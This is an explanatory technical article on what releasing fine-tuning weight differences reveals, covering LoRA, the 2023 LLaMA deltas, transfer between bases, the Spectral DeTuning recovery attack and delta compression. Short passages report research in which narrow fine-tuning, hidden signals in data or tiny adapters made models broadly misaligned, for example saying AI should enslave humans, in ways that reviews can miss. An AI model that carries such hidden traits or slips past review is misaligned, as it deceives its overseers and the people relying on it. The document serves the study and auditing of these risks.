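# Disclosing what fine-tuning changed in a model without releasing its full weights

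## What fine-tuning changes, and what can be disclosed about it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model that has already been trained. A developer takes a base model, often one that another company built, and trains it on a smaller, more specific body of data to turn it into, say, a chat assistant or a coding tool. The two models normally share an architecture but differ in their weights, the numbers the network multiplies its inputs by to compute an answer. A large language model has billions of weights. Many developers sell access to a fine-tuned model while keeping its weights private. They may still want to disclose what their training changed, or a customer or regulator may require them to, but some ways of disclosing it reveal the whole model.

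Call the base model's weights W0 and the fine-tuned model's W1. The residual is the difference between them, Δ = W1 − W0, which one gets by subtracting each number in the base from the number in the same position in the fine-tuned model. Papers on the subject also use the names delta, weight diff and diff vector, and Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call it a task vector. A network keeps its weights in matrices, usually a few hundred of them and far larger than this one, but two rows are enough to show the arithmetic:

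```
      W0                 W1              Δ = W1 − W0
[ 2.0  −1.0 ]      [ 2.1  −1.0 ]      [ 0.1   0.0 ]
[ 1.0   3.0 ]      [ 1.2   3.0 ]      [ 0.2   0.0 ]
```

Adding Δ to W0 gives back W1, so whoever holds the base and the complete residual holds the fine-tuned model.

### Size, sparsity and rank

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, gives the size of a residual. Here it is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22. This figure is hard to interpret without the norm of the base, which is √15, or about 3.87. The change is therefore 5.8% of the size of the weights. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of Earth-observation models, uses this ratio under the name relative weight change.

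Sparsity is the share of entries that are zero, which is 50% in the example. Rank is the smallest number of column-times-row products that sum to the matrix. The example has rank 1 because it equals a single product, the column (0.1, 0.2) times the row (1, 0). Moving the 0.2 one place to the right leaves the norm and sparsity unchanged but raises the rank to 2, because no single product can fill just the diagonal. A residual can therefore be sparse without being low-rank.

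In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train on rewards or preferences. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, yet the update matrices they checked reached 99.2–99.8% of the maximum rank. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged.

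Sparsity figures, however, depend heavily on how the weights are stored and how changes are counted. Most large released models use bf16, a 16-bit number format with 8 significant bits, and rounding to it erases any change smaller than half the gap between adjacent values. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, kept the weights in bf16 during a first round of fine-tuning runs, and 77–98% of the weights never changed. With 32-bit weights, at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same. *TopoTuner* (2026) counts a weight as changed if it moves by more than a millionth. By that count, full fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed 15% of the weights of Qwen3-8B-Base and 31% of those of Mistral-7B, far fewer than Mukherjee and colleagues' figures for supervised training would suggest. Developers who report sparsity should also report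 the number format and the threshold.

Another weakness of rank is that it counts a weak direction the same as a strong one. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of column-times-row products, ordered by strength. These strengths are the singular values, and their squares add up to the squared norm. In the diagonal version of the example, the strengths are 0.2 and 0.1, so the stronger product carries 80% of the squared norm although the rank is 2. Altaf found similar unevenness in a supervised fine-tune of Qwen2.5-0.5B. About 97% of its singular values exceeded a hundredth of the largest, close to the 99.6% for random noise, but the top direction held 4.2% of the squared norm, compared with 0.6% in noise. The weaker directions still mattered, since it took 54% of the directions to reach 90% of the total.

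Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fixes the rank of the residual in advance. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze W0 and trained only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the residual. A 4096 × 4096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B is 4096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4096, so together they have 65,536 entries, about 0.4% of the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two side lengths. For GPT-3, with rank 4 and only some of the matrices adapted, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 GB to 35 MB.

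LoRA residuals also tend to be small in norm. *NormTune* (2026) reports that LoRA and two related methods, even at rank 256, moved the weights much less than full fine-tuning did, especially in the earlier layers. *Memorization* (2025) found that most of the changes in a LoRA fine-tune of Llama were small relative to the weights they altered. An adapter still specifies Δ completely, because multiplying B by A and applying the method's fixed scaling constant gives every entry.

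### Four things a developer can release

A developer can publish the exact residual, which is all of Δ at full precision. The file may be as large as the model itself or a LoRA adapter of a few megabytes.

A lossy residual is Δ after the developer has removed some entries, some precision or whole layers. In the example, the developer might publish the 0.2 and set the 0.1 to zero. Setting most entries to zero is called sparsification.

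A description gives information about the weight changes or their effects without giving the values themselves. For example, a developer could report that only the first column changed, that the relative weight change was 5.8%, or that the model now declines questions about drug doses. Evaluation scores and summaries of the training data are also descriptions. Outsiders have to take a description on trust unless they can check it.

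Finally, the developer could prove cryptographically that the hidden residual has a stated property. For example, they could prove that the norm of Δ is below 0.25 without revealing any of its entries.

An auditor, a customer and a competitor would each want something different from a disclosure. Part of the auditor's job is to look for what nobody has thought to mention, so the exact residual together with the base model is more useful to them than a description or a proof. With both, the auditor can run the fine-tuned model, examine its internals and test hypotheses that the developer did not supply. A description or a proof limits the auditor to the developer's own questions, although a proof removes the need for trust on the points it covers. The auditor also needs assurance that the residual belongs to the model now serving the public.

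Customers mostly have narrower concerns. A hospital that has approved one version of a model wants to know whether the next version behaves differently on the tasks it uses the model for, and perhaps whether its own records were used in training. A good description may be enough, particularly if a proof ties it to the deployed weights. A competitor wants the capability, and can get it by downloading an exact residual and adding it to the public base model, without collecting the data or running the training. Disclosure is awkward because the release most useful for an unrestricted audit is also the most useful to a competitor.

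### Who can run the fine-tuned model

How much a release reveals depends on the base as much as on the residual. In the table below, a base is public if outsiders can obtain W0 and closed if they cannot. "Withheld" means that the developer releases nothing, or releases only descriptions or proofs. Running the model means having working weights on one's own machine, not sending queries to the developer's service.

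| | Exact residual | Lossy residual | Residual withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public base | Yes. W0 + Δ is the fine-tuned model. | Approximately. An outsider can run the base plus whatever remains of Δ; the quality depends on what the developer removed. | No. An outsider can run only the base. |
| Closed base | No. The outsider has nothing to add Δ to. | No, for the same reason. | No. |

When the base is public, a lossy residual may not keep the fine-tuned model private, because removing much of the update does not necessarily spoil the model. Altaf deleted the weaker directions of the update that turns the Qwen3-0.6B base into its instruct version, and tested the result on 300 GSM8K problems. Deleting directions that held 1.1% of the update's squared norm had no measurable effect, and deleting directions that held 59% lowered single-attempt accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. A developer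 who relies on lossiness to keep a model private has to show that the remaining model performs badly, not just how much of the update was removed.

The closed-base row assumes that people who receive the residual can't run the fine-tuned model without the base. Hu and colleagues note that their 35 MB adapter still needs the 350 GB base at deployment. But some people may have access to a closed base, and it may not stay closed. The upper row of the table applies to an auditor who receives W0 under a confidentiality agreement. If the base leaks, or its owner publishes it two years later, anyone with an exact residual can combine the two to get the complete model, and nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

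Both rows also assume that everyone means the same W0, so a useful disclosure names the exact revision of the base. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, an open model with published training stages, Altaf found that the supervised fine-tune's weights were unrelated to those of the main release of its own base, with a cosine similarity of 0.00. A checkpoint on a side branch, from late in pretraining, matched the fine-tune at 0.995. The difference between the fine-tune and the main release was nearly as concentrated in its top directions as the true residual, so a reviewer who looked only at that measure would not have noticed the wrong base.

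### Why review the change

Reviewing the difference saves work if the difference is small and many models share a base, and both are usually true. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, surveyed the language models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, and counted 447,457 fine-tuned models, more than 99% of the total. Three fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B differed from it by small amounts centred on zero, whereas models from the separately trained Mistral family, which has almost the same architecture, differed from it far more widely. In the seven pairs of base and instruct models that Altaf measured, the residual was 1–13% of the size of the weights. But Qwen's mathematics and coding specialists had residuals about as large as the base itself, and reviewing the difference for models like those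 is hardly less work than reviewing the whole model.

Many behaviours that worry safety researchers also arise during fine-tuning. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, and the share of its outputs that a classifier marked as toxic rose from 4.8% to 57%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word) rose only from 16.4 to 16.6. When they subtracted the residual from the base model instead of adding it, the toxic share fell to 0.8%, so the residual contained the behaviour in a form that could be added or removed.

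In *Training large language models on narrow tasks...*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report a less expected effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans; the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the same flawed code was paired with a user's explicit request for it, for example for a security class. The effect varies across questions, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, so a short test can miss it.

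A reviewer who reads the training data can still miss what fine-tuning on it will change. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*, describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but found that training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned, even though a reviewer would have seen only lists of harmless numbers.

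A small residual is easier to store and compare, but its size doesn't reliably predict its effect. Altaf replaced each matrix of the real update to Qwen3-0.6B with random numbers of the same norm. The base model solved 59.5% of GSM8K problems. With the random update it solved 4–6%, and with the real one, under a chat-style prompt, it solved 64.5%. In Ilharco and colleagues' toxicity experiment, by contrast, the random vector had no effect, while the real vector of the same norm greatly changed the outputs.

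*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme case so far. Training just 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Fixed random matrices spread those numbers across the network, so the residual alters far more than 13 weights, although little information is needed to rebuild it. The result depends on reinforcement learning, since supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain, because a second table in the paper lists the model at 88.2% before this training, using a baseline from another group's runs.

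Harmful changes can also be compact. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced broad misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model with rank-1 adapters on nine of its layers. That fine-tune would escape review under a rule that exempted fine-tunes below some norm, rank or file size.

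## Releasing the exact weight difference

The argument that an exact residual withholds nothing when the base is public has four premises:

1. Outsiders have a copy of W0.
2. Their copy matches the one that the developer subtracted to get Δ.
3. The published file contains every entry of Δ, without loss.
4. W1 = W0 + Δ.

Outsiders who add the difference to the base model's weights get the fine-tuned model's full weights, but not the training data, the system prompt or any filters around the developer's commercial service.

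Adding the difference to the base model's weights takes very little work. For Vicuna, a 2023 chat model first released as a weight difference, the FastChat repository provides a single command. It needs about 30 GB of CPU memory for the 7-billion-parameter version and 60 GB for the 13-billion-parameter version. An option that splits the large files keeps peak memory use below 16 GB.

Rounding causes small exceptions. Subtracting one stored number from another gives an exact result if each is at most twice the other, and light fine-tuning leaves most weights within that range. But a weight close to zero may change sign or grow several-fold, and the stored difference may then contain a rounding error. These errors should hardly affect how the recovered model behaves, though they would make a bit-for-bit comparison with the original fail.

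### The LLaMA deltas of 2023

A licence can let people obtain a base model but forbid them to share it. Meta released its LLaMA family of language models to researchers under such a licence in February 2023, and several groups that fine-tuned LLaMA published residuals instead of complete models.

The Alpaca project at Stanford fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 instructions with answers, which the team had generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. The team first released the data and the training recipe, and said it would release the weights if LLaMA's creators gave permission. It later released a "weight diff" under a non-commercial licence. According to Stanford's page for the file, applying the diff to Meta's LLaMA weights reconstructs the original Alpaca weights. The project's script, *weight diff*, makes the file by subtracting LLaMA's values from Alpaca's, one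 array of weights at a time. Its recovery function reverses the subtraction and by default runs a simple integrity check. The European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue of model openness, lists Alpaca's LLaMA base as the reason for the diff.

Vicuna came out on March 30, 2023. Its developer, the research organisation LMSYS, wrote in the FastChat repository that it was releasing delta weights "to comply with the LLaMA model license". LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* warns users that the delta does not work on its own and that they must apply it to the original LLaMA weights.

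OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chat assistant, gave the same legal reason but used a different operation, XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere. If four bits of the base are 1011 and the matching bits of the fine-tuned model are 1001, the XOR file contains 0010. Applying 0010 to 1011 flips the third bit and gives 1001. XOR never rounds, so the recovered files match the originals exactly. However, an XOR file works only with the base it was made from, because flipping the same bits in a different number gives an unrelated result.

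All three projects provided instructions for rebuilding the complete model, and none was trying to hide its fine-tune. Stanford had published Alpaca's training data before any weights, and OpenAssistant's model card lists the datasets, learning rate and number of training epochs. These projects are therefore poor precedents for a developer who hopes that a delta will keep a model confidential.

The format also did little to control how the models spread. The Hugging Face user myaniu added the Vicuna delta to LLaMA and posted the result as *Vicuna-7B*. It was labelled with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, although LMSYS had released the delta under a non-commercial one. LMSYS itself switched to publishing merged weights with version 1.3 on June 22, 2023, less than three months after the first delta. That version was still based on the original LLaMA, and Vicuna didn't move to Llama 2 until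 version 1.5 in August.

A restrictive licence limits who may lawfully combine the files, and a company with a legal department may well comply. But anyone who has the base weights can still add the difference to them and recover the full fine-tuned weights.

### An unnamed or mismatched base

OpenAssistant's instructions show how closely two copies of a base model may have to match. Users had to start from LLaMA files with five specified checksums (short codes that change if a file's contents do), convert them with a specific revision of the conversion software, and check fourteen more checksums on the converted files. The project warned that the wrong version of any software dependency could make the weights incompatible with the XOR files. It also relayed users' reports that another model on Hugging Face could serve as the base for people who could not get LLaMA from Meta.

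Leaving the version of a public base unnamed does little to stop outsiders from reconstructing the finished model. Most model families have only a few public versions, so an outsider can add the residual to each one and see which sum gives a working model. If the developer has published checksums of the finished model, as OpenAssistant did, the outsider can use them to confirm the match. The omission is most likely to hurt honest reviewers, who may compare the fine-tune with the wrong checkpoint, as could easily have happened with the OLMo model that Altaf examined.

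Subtraction also tolerates a mismatched base better than XOR does. A residual added to a base close to the right one can still give a useful model, which matters most when the right base is closed.

### Adding the residual to a different base

Outsiders who lack a closed base can't compute W1, but they can add the residual to another model that they do have.

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this on two versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama. They subtracted the Llama 3.0 base from Llama 3.0 Instruct, which Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions, and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base without any further training. They also did the reverse, adding the Llama 3.1 difference to the Llama 3.0 base. The table gives percentage scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions;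 LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH; and the average over all ten tests in the study.

| Model | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4 | 0.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 residual | 83.3 | 16.1 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 80.5 | 16.0 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 55.2 |
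| Llama 3.0 base | 34.5 | 0.0 | 55.6 | 17.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base + 3.1 residual | 76.6 | 15.8 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 on GSM8K; see below | | | | 49.8 |

In the order of the columns, Llama 3.0 Instruct's scores on the four named tests were 76.6, 14.0, 81.1 and 28.8.

Adding the 3.0 residual raised the newer base's score by 46.9 points on IFEval and 15.7 on LiveCodeBench, putting it slightly above Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct on both. On MATH, the resulting model scored well below Llama 3.1 Instruct but slightly above Llama 3.0 Instruct, the model the residual came from.

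The reverse transfer is closer to a closed-base developer's situation. Suppose Meta had kept Llama 3.1 private and published only the residual of its Instruct version. Anyone with Llama 3.0 could have reached an average of 53.0, compared with 55.2 for the model Meta was withholding.

Lin and colleagues explain the result through linear mode connectivity, the finding that a straight line through weight space can connect two trained networks without the error rising along the way. Their derivation also assumes that fine-tuning changes both base models in nearly the same way. That assumption almost guarantees the result, because if the two residuals are nearly equal, one can replace the other. The evidence for transfer therefore has to come from the experiments, which also show where transfer fails.

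In a controlled test, the researchers fine-tuned five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and then swapped the residuals among them. Three checkpoints came from general pretraining, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps, and two came from a later stage that used higher-quality and more technical data. The final checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning. Adding the residual from the other late checkpoint raised its score to 77.1%, higher than the 75.5% it reached through direct fine-tuning. Adding the residual from the 300,000-step checkpoint instead lowered its score to 19.6%.

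Transfer in the other direction did little to improve weak models. The checkpoint from the end of general pretraining scored 24.4% on its own and 24.0% with the residual from the final checkpoint, while direct fine-tuning raised its score to 60.4%. A recipient model apparently needs to be close to the original base and already fairly capable.

Differences in architecture are a larger obstacle. Some layers have different shapes in Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, so Lin and colleagues could add the residual only where the shapes matched. This raised Llama 3.1's score on GSM8K from 56.6% to 57.1%, compared with 71.2% after direct fine-tuning. Transfer may fail even between successive versions of one model. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, by Gu, Fu and colleagues, reports that adapters and similar small modules often perform substantially worse after an update to the base model they were trained on.

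An outsider with training data can sometimes make the residual work on a poorly matched model. The OLMo model that had fallen to 19.6% reached 78.6% after further fine-tuning, about three points higher than with direct fine-tuning. The comparison somewhat favours the transferred residual, because it already reflected a round of training on the mathematics data. Further fine-tuning also requires suitable data, and a competitor may have wanted the residual to avoid collecting that data.

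All these experiments used related models. If the owner trained the closed base from scratch, there may be no related public model to add the residual to. The risk is much higher if the owner has released an earlier version, or if the closed base is an open model with some extra pretraining.

### Recovering a hidden base from its fine-tunes

Some developers instead publish complete fine-tuned models and keep the base private, for example because the base has had no safety training. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that outsiders can recover the base's weights from several such releases if the developer made them with LoRA.

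The attacker in their study has several complete models that share one base. Each model's adapter is already merged into its weights, and the attacker has neither the base nor the separate adapters. Take one weight matrix and call its version in the i-th model Fᵢ. It equals the base matrix plus a change Mᵢ of low rank. The attack, Spectral DeTuning, looks for the single matrix W that best explains all the versions at once:

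```
minimise  Σᵢ ‖Fᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖²   subject to  rank(Mᵢ) ≤ r
```

The limit on rank is essential, because without it any W would fit, with each Mᵢ absorbing whatever was left over. The algorithm alternates between estimating the changes and estimating the base:

1. Average all the Fᵢ to get a first guess at W.
2. Subtract the guess from each Fᵢ, apply the singular value decomposition to the remainder, and keep only the r strongest directions. The result is the new estimate of Mᵢ.
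3. Subtract each estimated Mᵢ from its Fᵢ and average the results to get a better guess at W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess settles.

Two fine-tunes generally aren't enough to determine the base weights W, because their difference can be split into two low-rank parts in many ways, and each split implies a different W. Additional fine-tunes rule out most of these splits, since the same W has to fit every model.

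The attacker doesn't need to know the rank in advance. Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another cancels the base and leaves the difference between their adapters. The rank of that difference is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. By comparing every pair, Horwitz and colleagues worked out the individual ranks correctly in hundreds of tests. The same comparison exposes a model that doesn't belong, because its difference from the others has full rank. Layers that no one fine-tuned are identical in every model, so the attacker can copy them.

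High ranks made the procedure slow and inaccurate, so the researchers began with a rank limit of 1 and doubled it whenever progress stalled. In the Stable Diffusion test, over 95% of layers reached a mean squared error of 10⁻¹⁶ or lower, compared with fewer than 40% without the gradual increase.

The table below gives the error as the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared difference from the true base weights, averaged over layers. Lower is better. The "before" column gives the error for the fine-tuned models themselves. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, and DPO is a later round of training on human or AI preferences.

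| Base model | Fine-tunes used | Error before | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator | 5 | −6.9 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, after SFT | 12 | −8.7 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, after DPO | 8 | −9.9 | −22.1 |

An error of −22 corresponds to a typical deviation of about 10⁻¹¹ per weight. The recovered models also behaved like the originals. On a scale of perceptual difference, images from the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion models differed from the base model's by 0.514, while the recovered model's differed by 0.009. For Mistral, the attack took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards and needed no training data. An attacker can't measure the true error without the base model, but can check how well the estimates fit the published models, which correlates with the true error at 0.994.

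The Stable Diffusion result is the most realistic because those fine-tunes came from a public marketplace. Horwitz and colleagues trained the Mistral fine-tunes themselves, and in 2024 they knew of no major model family whose developer had released several versions aligned with LoRA. The attack weakens as rank rises. In one ViT test with five fine-tunes, raising the rank from 16 to 32 worsened the error from −13.5 to −4.8, which is about the error of an ordinary fine-tuned model before the attack. Rounding the merged weights to a 16-bit format should also make the recovery less precise, because rounding errors aren't low-rank. The researchers left open the case of full fine-tuning, which is probably the hardest because it sets no limit on rank.

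The paper that introduced Spectral DeTuning reported no known defence and pointed out that developers can't retract models that are already public. Later work treats the attack as a standard threat. *LoREnc* (2026) proposes an encryption scheme for base models and adapters and tests it against Spectral DeTuning. Random keys and keys derived from the adapter alone did not stop the attack. The proposed scheme, which also uses the structure of the base model, kept the recovery error high even when the attacker had collected many adapters. It added 0.19% to the parameters of Stable Diffusion's main network and 0.40% to the computation. These tests are evidence that the scheme resists one known attack, but they don't prove that no attack can work.

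### What a closed-base developer gives away

Publishing one adapter reveals the full fine-tuning change, including any traces of the training data it contains. It also reveals part of the base model's design, because the adapter's matrices must fit the layers they modify. For example, an adapter with a 4096 × 8 matrix modifies a layer with 4,096 outputs. Anyone with a closely related model can try the adapter on it. The base weights stay hidden, since the same adapter would fit any base model of the right shape.

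Publishing many adapters adds to these disclosures and lets outsiders compare what the developer changed for different customers or between versions. It still doesn't make Spectral DeTuning possible, because that attack needs merged models that each contain a copy of the base, which adapters lack. Training does leave some trace of the base in each adapter, because the base determines which changes are useful, but this attack can't recover the base's weights from that trace.

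The danger comes from combining adapters with merged models. A developer who publishes a merged model and, separately, its exact adapter reveals the base, because W0 = W1 − Δ. Anyone with another adapter for that base can then build the complete model. Outsiders can also recover the base from several merged LoRA models without any adapters. Even if the developer publishes only one merged model, without its adapter, outsiders can try adapters made for other customers on it, because it is close to the base.

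## Sparsified and compressed weight differences

A developer who does not want to publish an exact residual can publish an approximation, such as a tenth of its entries or every entry rounded to one bit. If the base model is public, anyone can add the approximation to it, so whether this withholds anything depends on how well the resulting model works.

Most of the evidence comes from work on saving memory when serving many fine-tunes of one base model. A company that serves dozens of them can keep a single copy of the base in memory, plus a small file for each fine-tune, so researchers have spent several years looking for the smallest weight difference that still gives a good model. A developer who releases a compressed difference but hopes to keep the fine-tune private needs the opposite, a difference that can't be used to reconstruct a good model.

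### Dropping entries at random

The simplest method is DARE ("drop and rescale"), from *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu et al., 2023). It sets each entry of the weight difference to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p.

The division keeps the average right. An entry δ becomes 0 with probability p and δ/(1 − p) otherwise, so:

```
mean     = (1 − p) · δ/(1 − p)         = δ
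variance = (1 − p) · δ²/(1 − p)² − δ²  = δ² · p/(1 − p)
```

At p = 0.9 the variance is 9δ², so the typical error is three times as large as the entry. At p = 0.99 it is about ten times as large. This increase in variance can explain why the method eventually stops working. Yu and colleagues' proof can't, because it covers only the mean and holds for every drop rate below 100%.

In an example layer with one output and ten inputs that all equal 1, the residual's entries, in thousandths, are 3, −1, 2, 1, −2, 1, 2, −1, 1 and −1. Together they add 5 to the output, in the same units. At a drop rate of p = 0.9, one entry survives on average, and each surviving entry is multiplied by ten. If only the third survives, the residual adds 20, and if only the fifth survives, it subtracts 20. The average over all draws is still 5, but the squares of the entries sum to 27, so the standard deviation is √(9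 × 27), or about 15.6. That is about three times the intended change, which is too much noise for the layer to be useful.

Repeating the same ten entries 400 times gives a layer with 4,000 inputs. The exact contribution is then 2,000, and the standard deviation is about 312, or 16% of it. Errors partly cancel in a wide layer, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that larger models tolerate higher drop rates. But the example favors DARE because its contributions mostly add up. In a real layer, many contributions cancel, and the error can be larger than the residual's total contribution. The model may still work if the error is small compared with the output of the base weights.

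In the supervised fine-tunes that Yu and colleagues examined, most entries of the residual were within 0.002 of zero. They could drop 90% of the entries with little loss in performance, and 99% for the 70-billion-parameter version of WizardMath, a mathematics model. Without DARE's rescaling, dropping just 30–40% noticeably hurt performance. DARE also failed on models that had gone through continued pretraining, whose residuals had entries of around 0.03. Zeroing just 10% of the fine-tuned weights themselves, instead of the differences, reduced performance almost to nothing.

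### One bit per entry

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, removed precision instead of entries. For each weight matrix they kept the sign of every entry and one scale, the average absolute size of the entries. For a residual with the entries 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0, the scale is 0.075:

```
      Δ            one-bit version
[ 0.1  0.0 ]     [ 0.075  −0.075 ]
[ 0.2  0.0 ]     [ 0.075  −0.075 ]
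```

The method treats zero as negative, so it changes two weights that fine-tuning left unchanged. The squared error is 55% of the squared norm of Δ. For a large matrix whose entries are normally distributed around zero, it would be about 36%, so the approximation would still be crude.

Liu and colleagues then adjusted the scales, one number per matrix, to match the compressed model's outputs to those of the full fine-tune on 800 short passages of web text. This took about ten minutes for a 70-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, the Llama 2 7B base scored 13.57% and Llama 2 7B Chat scored 22.74%. The one-bit version of Chat scored 18.27% before the adjustment and 20.24% after it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the adjusted version scored 44.95% and Llama 2 7B Chat scored 45.32%.

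Reducing the rank hurt the model more than reducing the precision. When the researchers kept only the 16 strongest directions of each matrix, the model scored 7.13% on GSM8K, which is lower than the base model's score. With 128 directions, it scored 17.82%. This agrees with Altaf's finding that the weaker directions of an update hold much of its squared norm.

*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) reports that slight changes to the scale can degrade the model, and that using more bits per entry improves the result.

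### Pipelines that combine the two

DeltaZip (Yao and Klimovic, 2023) deletes some entries of the weight difference and stores the rest at low precision. In *DeltaDQ*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024) divided each row of the weight difference into groups, dropped entries at random within each group, rescaled the remaining entries and rounded them to a few bits. They chose the group size by measuring how much each option distorted the attention scores in the model's first layer.

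Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on WizardMath-7B, which had an accuracy of 55.49% in their test without compression. Magnitude pruning keeps the largest entries and deletes the rest.

| Stated compression | Magnitude pruning | DARE | DeltaZip | DeltaDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 52.00 | 53.67 | 53.60 | 54.20 |
| 8× | 32.37 | 50.11 | 46.63 | 52.69 |
| 16× | 15.84 | 48.59 | 47.38 | 52.99 |
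| 32× | 2.27 | 46.09 | 46.47 | 52.69 |
| 64× | 0.30 | 29.94 | 45.94 | 52.69 |
| 128× | 0.00 | 1.81 | 26.61 | 52.69 |

Keeping the largest entries worked much worse than keeping a random selection and rescaling it. DARE worked up to 32× compression, but its performance collapsed beyond that, as expected from the variance formula. The 70-billion-parameter WizardMath was more robust. At 16× compression, DARE scored 81.12% and DeltaZip 80.74%, compared with 81.80% for the original model.

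DeltaDQ's highest compression ratios deserve some scepticism. Its score is the same at 32×, 64× and 128× because the weights are the same. In all three cases the method keeps one entry in eight at 4 bits each, and the higher ratios come from sorting the values into 4 or 8 parts so that each part needs fewer bits per value. With 16 parts, every part contains a single repeated value, and the formula for the ratio counts almost no storage. But rebuilding the residual also requires knowing which part each entry belongs to and where in the matrix it goes. In a matrix with 4,096 columns, storing a 12-bit column number for each surviving entry would reduce the 128× figure to about 10×. The 32× figure is more plausible, because a developer who drops entries at random can publish the random seed instead of a list of positions.

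The same caution applies to UltraDelta, the method in *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025). Its 80× compression for 7-billion-parameter models comes from keeping 5% of the entries (20×) and storing them in 4 bits instead of 16 (4×). For 13-billion-parameter models it keeps 3%, which gives 133×. UltraDelta drops fewer entries in layers where they vary more, and it drops the same share of the entries at each rounded value to preserve the shape of the overall distribution. It then multiplies the remaining entries by an extra factor γ, usually between 0.5 and 1. A γ of 0.5 cuts the variance to a quarter but halves the average change, which pulls the model back towards the base.

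At 7 billion parameters, UltraDelta averaged 45.57 across three benchmarks, one each for a chat, a mathematics and a coding model, while the full fine-tunes averaged 45.37. At 13 billion, the averages were 52.05 and 50.94. Such small leads on three benchmarks could be chance, but the scores make it hard to claim that deleting 95% of a residual keeps the fine-tune private.

### Heavily trained models compress badly

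All of the language models in these tests are from the Llama 2 generation or thereabouts, with fairly light fine-tuning. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *D-QRELO*, found that the older methods do much worse on recent models. To find out why, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on increasing amounts of the same mathematics dataset and measured the residuals:

| Training examples | Mean absolute entry | Mean singular value | Entropy |
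|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.00049 | 0.018 | 8.93 |
| 300,000 | 0.00105 | 0.055 | 9.35 |
| 5 million | 0.00149 | 0.097 | 9.62 |
| 14 million | 0.00215 | 0.127 | 9.84 |

Entropy here measures how varied the entries are, and more varied entries take more bits to describe. The size of the entries also matters, because doubling every entry doubles the error from rounding it to one bit. That error is still the same share of the residual, but it is larger relative to the base weights, which haven't grown, so it disturbs the model more.

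On GSM8K, the mathematics fine-tune OpenMath2 scored 88.93% and its base model 5.45%. BitDelta's one-bit version of the fine-tune scored only 39.19%. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, BitDelta lost nearly all the gain from training a Qwen3 8B model on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The base scored 7.78%, the full fine-tune 45.56% and the one-bit version 8.13%.

An experiment by Altaf suggests that DARE would struggle on some recent models too. He added random noise to each weight matrix in the instruct version of Qwen3-0.6B, with the same norm as the real update to that matrix, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 64.5% to 11.9%. When DARE drops half of the update (p = 0.5), its expected squared error equals the update's squared norm, so it adds as much error as Altaf's noise did. Unlike the noise, DARE's error is largest where the weights changed most, but dropping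 even half of this update might badly damage the model.

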